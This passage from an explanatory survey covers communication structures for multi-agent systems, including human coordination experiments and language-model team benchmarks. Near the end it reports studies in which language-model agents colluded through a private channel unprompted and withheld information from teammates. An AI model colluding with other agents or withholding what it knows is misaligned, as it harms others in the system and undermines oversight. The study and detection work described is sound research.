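| Effect on the other basin, $c$ | Total cost separately | Total cost together | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.025 |
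| 1 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.044 |

If using the link costs 0.03 per step, the controllers should switch it on when $c=1$ and off when $c$ falls to 0.5.

A real system has many possible links, so a designer needs a quick way to narrow them down. Fele and colleagues describe one method that groups controllers if a shared limit restricted their choices at the previous step. Two vehicles would then plan together only when the need to avoid a collision had affected their routes. Another method calculates each link's Shapley value and divides the system using a threshold on that value.

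Links may save less than a model predicts. Fele and colleagues cite simulations in which densely linked controllers were more sensitive to errors in their models of how the parts interact. When those models were very uncertain, fully separate controllers could be more robust. They also cite a case in which more cooperation made performance worse. A designer should therefore test links with realistic errors before adding them.

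### Choosing neighbours when bandwidth is limited

Robots may have to learn as they work which links are useful. In *Self-Configurable Mesh-Networks for Scalable Distributed Submodular Bandit Optimization*, Xu and Tzoumas let each agent choose an action and a limited number of neighbours to listen to. The neighbours send only their own current actions, which keeps messages short.

An agent measures how useful its neighbours are by how much their work overlaps with its own:

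$$f(a_i)-f(a_i\mid\text{neighbours' actions}).$$

The overlap between an agent's action and its neighbours' actions is what the action would contribute alone minus what it adds to theirs. If a camera sees 10 targets and its neighbour already sees 4 of them, the camera adds 6, so the overlap is 4. Hearing from a camera with no overlap would not help it avoid duplicated work. Each agent gradually becomes more likely to pick neighbours and actions that have worked well.

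Xu and Tzoumas tested this in a simulation of eight cameras watching four street blocks. Each block had a camera on either side, and each camera could listen to only one other. The most useful neighbour was the camera across the same block, but for six of the eight cameras the nearest neighbour was in the next block. Average coverage over 3,000 rounds was 56.5% when cameras listened to their nearest neighbour, 64.5% when they chose neighbours at random and 71.9% when they learned whom to listen to. The cameras took about 1,000 rounds to find the best links, so the method suits long tasks better than short ones.

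More neighbours can also slow each decision. In another simulation, 50 cameras had 300 seconds to improve their coverage, and sending one action took 0.03 seconds. The table shows average coverage over that time for three computing speeds.

| Neighbours per camera | 0.01 seconds per evaluation | 0.03 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 56.1% | 52.2% |
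| 3 | 59.1% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 55.7% | 50.0% |

The first neighbour accounts for most of the gain. Adding more neighbours helps slightly when computing is fast but reduces coverage when it is slow, because the cameras then complete fewer rounds. The differences between one and three neighbours are small compared with the variation between runs, so a designer could reasonably choose one neighbour at all three speeds.

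Sending messages through the whole network can be much slower than coordinating with a few chosen neighbours. With faster messages, a method that used the whole network completed 493 rounds in 300 seconds with 10 cameras, but only 15 with 50 cameras. The method with up to five chosen neighbours per camera completed 2,142 rounds in the same time with either number of cameras.

Other recent work treats communication as a limited resource. *Bandwidth-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination with Utility-Guided Coalition Formation* (Hull, Fitch and Best, 2025) addresses how to choose groups of robots when bandwidth is limited. *CoCoPlan* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the timing of communication between robots as they explore unknown environments. The paper reports a 58.6% reduction in overhead and support for up to 100 robots, and its hardware tests include an office and a disaster-response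 scenario.

### Putting a price on channels between AI agents

For teams of AI agents, Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a price for each agent and each communication channel. The price of a channel covers the text that the agents have to process, the delay, and the risk that one agent's mistake misleads the other. If $C$ is the set of active agents, $E_C$ is the set of channels between them and $c_{ij}$ is the price of a channel, the aim is to maximise

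$$U(C,E_C)-\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E_C}c_{ij}.$$

Here $U$ is the value of the team's work minus the cost of the agents themselves. With five agents, connecting every pair adds the cost of ten channels, even if one agent could do the task alone.

Eslami gives an algorithm for choosing the agents but leaves the joint choice of agents and channels to future work. At each step, the algorithm finds the agent that would add the most value and adds it if that value exceeds its price. Otherwise the algorithm stops, which can be too early. Suppose one agent would add 10 at a price of 12, while another would add 5 at a price of 1. The algorithm stops at the first agent and never reaches the second. Ranking agents by value minus price would avoid this mistake.

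In a simulation with eight candidate agents, the algorithm achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value while using an average of 1.96 agents. Using all eight and letting them all communicate achieved only 38.8%. But the algorithm's result fell as low as 66% when the agents' contributions did not have diminishing returns or the estimates of their value were noisy. The simulation used artificial values instead of real language models, so these figures show how the algorithm behaves under known conditions, not how much it would save in practice.

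### When to stop adding links

The same comparison of value and price gives a stopping rule for links:

1. For each possible link, estimate how much it would raise welfare given the links already in place, and subtract its full cost.
2. Add the link with the largest net gain, then estimate the others again.
3. When no single link has a positive net gain, test small sets of links that may work only together.
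4. Remove any link whose cost is greater than the welfare lost without it.
5. Stop when no addition or removal helps.

In the earlier example with three agents and actions A, B and C, suppose the designer wants to raise the worst stable welfare and each link costs 3. Linking agents 2 and 3 raises this welfare from 0 to 6, and then linking agents 1 and 2 raises it to 10. Linking agents 1 and 3 as well adds nothing, so the designer should stop at two links. If each link costs 5, the designer should stop after the first, because the second adds only 4.

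Step 3 matters when messages need relaying. Suppose agent 3 needs information worth 10 from agent 1, and agent 2 is the only possible relay. Neither of the two links is useful alone, so a designer who tests links one at a time would add neither. If each costs 3, adding both gives a net gain of 4.

A designer can test whether a link is worth keeping by switching it off for a trial period. If welfare falls by less than the link costs, the link should go. The trial should cover both busy and quiet periods, because a link between flood basins, for example, may look useless until the gate opens.

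A drop in completed rounds is another warning sign, especially if agents spend more time waiting for messages than acting on them. With large groups, the designer can also record how often an update changes the agents' actions. If groups of five nearly always keep their current actions, they could meet less often, or only when conditions change.

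## Testing a communication structure with people and language models

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that a permitted group always finds its best joint action. People and language models often don't, so a designer needs to test a structure with the kind of agents that will use it. The most informative experiments change who can talk to whom while keeping the task, the agents and the budget the same.

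### People who must differ from their neighbours

Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, ran 38 games with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In each game, 38 students each controlled one point in a network and tried to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. Radio operators face the same problem when each needs a channel that nobody nearby is using. In most games, students saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. They could change colour at any time but couldn't talk. They had five minutes to finish, with the minimum number of colours needed for a solution.

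Four of the six networks were based on a ring. In the other two, new members tended to link to members who already had many links, which produced a few hubs. The average times below count an unsolved game as 300 seconds.

| Network | Colours | Average distance (links) | Games solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 s |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s |
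| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s |
| Ring with two well-connected leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s |
| Hubs, 2 links per new member | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s |
| Hubs, 3 links per new member | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s |

Extra links made the ring games faster, even though they gave some players more neighbours to avoid matching. Kearns and colleagues suggest that conflicts passed through fewer players before someone could resolve them.

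The hub networks are harder to compare with the rings, because the number of colours, the number of links and the distances all changed together. Giving every agent more information can make a group slower. In some games, everyone could see the whole network, which helped on the rings but seems to have hurt on the hub networks. Players failed all four hub games with the full view but solved six of the other eight hub games.

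Kearns and colleagues also ran a simple program on the same networks. It repeatedly picked a player with a conflict and gave that player a colour no neighbour was using, or a random colour if the neighbours were using all of them. The program needed 378 colour changes on the plain ring but 8,797 on the ring with leaders, where people were fastest. A structure that works well for people may therefore work poorly for software, and vice versa.

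### The same networks with opposite tasks

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, tested whether a structure that helps people agree hinders them when they must differ. They gave 36 students both tasks on the same 18 networks. Each network started as a chain of six teams of six. Teammates were all linked to one another, and a single link joined each team to the next. The researchers then moved one end of each link within a team to a random player with probability $q$, which ranged from 0 to 1. The total stayed at 95 links, but as $q$ rose, long-distance links replaced more of the links within teams.

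In the agreement task, all 36 players had to choose the same colour out of nine. In the other task, neighbours had to choose different colours. Each player earned \$2 if the whole group succeeded within three minutes, and nothing otherwise. The students solved 17 of the 18 agreement games and all 18 of the others.

Agreement took longer on the tight teams ($q$ of 0.2 or less) than on the more random networks ($q$ of 0.4 or more), while differing took longer on the random networks. Both differences were statistically significant. In the agreement games on tight teams, each team quickly settled on one colour, and the teams then spent most of the time in a standoff with each other. The one failure was on the original chain, with $q=0$.

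The number of colours may explain part of the result for the differing task. An intact team of six needs six colours, but a random network with 95 links usually needs fewer. Since Judd and colleagues always supplied the minimum number needed, players on the random networks probably had fewer colours. The sample is also small, with one group of students and three games per task at each value of $q$.

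The ring games are consistent with this result, even though long-distance links helped people differ there, because differing with only two colours is a form of agreement. Suppose every second player on a ring swaps the names of the two colours. Two neighbours with different colours now call them by the same name, so the players have solved the task exactly when everyone uses the same name. One player's choice therefore determines everyone else's, and short paths help. In the chain of teams, each team can nearly solve its own part alone, because only one or two links connect it to other teams. The designer should therefore ask whether a local choice restricts agents far away, as well as whether neighbours must match or differ.

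The choice of score matters too. If each team in the original chain picks its own colour, at least 90 of the 95 links still join players who match. This is a good result under the score used for local messages, which counts mismatches, but the students earned nothing for it because they were paid only if everyone agreed.

### People who prefer different outcomes

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) ran 81 games in which 36 people had to agree on one of two colours. Some players earned more if the group chose red, and others if it chose blue. In 27 games, the players with the most links were a minority who preferred one colour. The group agreed in 24 of these games, each time on the minority's preferred colour.

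A network can help people agree and still lead them to the worse of two outcomes. Suppose 30 players each earn \$1.50 if the group agrees on blue and \$0.50 if it agrees on red, while six well-connected players earn the reverse. Agreement on blue pays the group \$48 in total, and agreement on red pays only \$24. A designer who measured only agreement would count either outcome as a success.

Closer contact between leaders doesn't necessarily help a group agree. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* describes an online game in which 16 people belonged to two factions that preferred different colours. The distance between the factions' leaders varied from one to four links, and agreement was no easier when the leaders were closer.

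Letting people build their own network may be worse than giving them one. In later voting games at the laboratory in Pennsylvania, players could buy links while they voted. They reached agreement in 41% of games, far less often than players on networks the researchers had chosen.

### Five structures for language models

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. The study tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted four of the six benchmarks, and eight of those models attempted the other two. All configurations used the same prompts and tools for a given task.

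An earlier version of the study, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describes the structures in detail:

- *Single agent*: one agent does the whole task.
- *Independent*: three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The collaboration set contains only single agents.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks their work and combines it over up to five rounds. The communication graph is a star, with the orchestrator in the middle.
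- *Decentralised*: three agents can all message one another, and they debate for three rounds before settling on an answer. This is a clique that has to agree.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send some messages to each other.

These links only allow agents to exchange messages. A team may still fail to find its group best response, so the inclusion rule doesn't guarantee that adding links leaves the agents at least as well off.

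### Which tasks gained and which lost

The next table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
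| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams gained almost as much there and did best on office tasks (+6%) and web research (+9%). Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on the crafting and software-repair tasks, though hybrid teams lost the least on both. The average change across all tasks and team structures was only −0.3% because large gains and large losses offset each other.

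Judging by the agents' logs, financial analysis and crafting may differ so much because agents can work on the parts of a financial analysis at the same time, but crafting steps must be done in order. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and the team can combine their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, then place the materials, then craft the item. When a team divided this task, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The team spent its effort on messages about a task that one agent could finish in three turns.

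The centralised teams' advantage on the financial task may partly reflect extra computing. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, but a single agent had at most 10 steps, while a centralised team could use 45 (three agents, five rounds and three steps per round), not counting the orchestrator's. Centralised teams also averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The losses at crafting are harder to dismiss, because those teams did worse despite having more steps.

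Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts identical for fairness, so a team with prompts written for its structure might do better.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimate from the logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the figures are 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, and agents in a debate can challenge one another. Independent teams have neither check, so every mistake reaches the final answer.

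Independent teams had an overall failure rate of 63.0%, only 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. This structure is also an unusually weak form of teamwork, since the program that joined the answers didn't even take a majority vote.

Checking prevents some errors but introduces others. Agents left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. But agents that communicate can misread messages or disagree about who is doing what. Such failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. Adding direct links to an orchestrated team may therefore do more harm than good, unless the agents have a clear use for them.

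Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers on web research. The differences were only two to five percentage points, but they are a reason to try the stronger model as the workers first.

### What changes as models improve

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents were unlikely to improve the result when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. As models improve, single agents pass this threshold on more tasks, so fewer tasks benefit from a team.

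The threshold has exceptions on both sides. Single agents averaged 62.9% on office tasks, yet decentralised teams gained 6%. On command-line tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4%, and centralised teams did worse than that. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Their full statistical model, which also uses the number of tools and measures of coordination, picked the best structure in 87% of the configurations not used to fit it. But it explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores.

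The main tests used GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Kim and colleagues then tried three newer models on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41% |

All three models scored the same on a general index of capability, but the two that did worse alone gained far more from a team. A designer should therefore measure the single agent on the actual task instead of relying on a model's general reputation. The table probably overstates the gains, because it shows the best of four structures, chosen after the results were known. With 100 tasks, GPT-5.2's three-point difference could easily be chance.

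The statistical model also wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three of these newer models, when centralised or decentralised teams performed best each time. Even newer models have since overtaken all twelve, so designers should repeat the comparison instead of assuming that the threshold is still 45%.

The best team size also depends on the model. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven, and centralised teams using it gained little beyond five.

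### Permission to coordinate without the ability

A team can fail even when the agents share a goal, have a direct link and could each solve the problem alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. They made two partial maps of each maze, each with about half the squares hidden, that together showed the whole maze. A model first solved the maze alone with the full map, then alone with both partial maps. Finally, two copies of the same model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move.

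The score was the share of the route that the agents completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Half of the models scored almost perfectly with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse with two partial maps. Nearly all scored lower still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

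In one failed game, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed the mismatch at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order.

Part of the gap may come from the rules, since a model working alone could review its whole solution before submitting it, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time. The task also covers only one kind of teamwork. But the comparison with two partial maps is valuable because it separates combining scattered information from communicating with a partner, which designers could easily confuse.

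Davidson and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a stronger model take the first few turns and then replacing it with a weaker one. When they paired two different models, the results also depended on which one spoke first. A designer may therefore be able to improve a pair's results by changing who starts, without adding any links.

Some agents can communicate but don't share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight models had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers replaced one side of the communication with a program to find out whether a model was unable to cooperate or was withholding information. Without any change to the network, explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the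 performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone.

Most of these tests involve fewer than ten agents. In the larger networks discussed earlier, teams of 36 open-source models with competing incentives reached consensus in 7.6% of games, while students reached it in 89% of the 27 voting games with a well-connected minority. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and some of the models' games allowed no communication, but it gives no reason to expect models to coordinate as people do on a large network.

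### Subgroups with a private channel

More communication can also help a subgroup pursue its own aim. *Colosseum* tests this by giving two agents in a cooperative task a channel that the others can't read. It measures *regret*, the welfare lost compared with a reference outcome. If subgroup $S$ switches to $a'_S$ while the others keep their usual actions, the loss is

$$W(a^{\text{ref}})-W(a'_S,a_{-S}).$$

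Ideally, the reference is the best joint action, but in practice it can be the outcome the agents reach when nobody colludes. *Coalition advantage* is a measure of this kind, used to look for collusion in a subgroup's actions. A language model separately judges the messages between the subgroup's members.

Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude once they had a private channel, even though nobody had told them to. Agents often planned in their messages to collude but then chose harmless actions. A designer who read only the messages would therefore raise false alarms, while checking only the actions would miss failed attempts.

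The test gives models an opportunity to collude that many real systems may not offer, so it shows what models might do with a private channel, not how often collusion occurs. Two agents who misunderstand each other also lower welfare, so a fall in welfare doesn't prove collusion.

### A test protocol

These experiments suggest the following order for testing a structure:

1. Measure a single agent with the same budget as the whole team. Choose the limit that matters in practice, such as money, time or tokens, and count messages towards it. If three agents have ten steps each, give the single agent 30. Also let it make several attempts and choose among them, since a team's advantage may come only from having more tries.
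2. Split the necessary information in two and give both halves to one agent. Then give one half each to two agents. If the first test fails, the task is too hard or the information is too scattered. If only the second fails, improve the agents' instructions or choose a different agent to start before changing any links.
3. Change one feature of the structure at a time. When moving links, keep their number and the agents' options the same. Compare an orchestrated team with and without direct links before changing its size or models.
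4. Include several types of task: one that divides into separate parts, one in which every step depends on the last, one in which agents must agree and one in which neighbours must differ. Report each result separately, because an average can hide large gains and losses.
5. Use the same tasks for every structure, and enough of them. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 tasks, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. After choosing the best structure, test it again on new tasks.
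6. Repeat the test at the size at which the system will run, and again whenever the model changes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) treats the number of agents as a factor in its own right.
7. For each subgroup that gains a link, record how its members' payoff, everyone else's payoff and total welfare change. Include people who are affected but take no action.

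For the last step, suppose the designer gives two agents a private channel and compares the results with and without it. Four patterns call for different responses:

| Pair's payoff | Others' payoff | Total welfare | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +2 | +6 | Keep the channel |
| +4 | −1 | +3 | Keep it if the pair can compensate the others |
| +4 | −7 | −3 | Close it or change the pair's incentives |
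| −2 | −1 | −3 | Help the pair communicate, or close it |

The third and fourth patterns lower welfare by the same amount. In the third, the pair gains at the others' expense, and better communication could make the harm worse. In the fourth, the pair also loses, so clearer rules might be enough to fix the problem.
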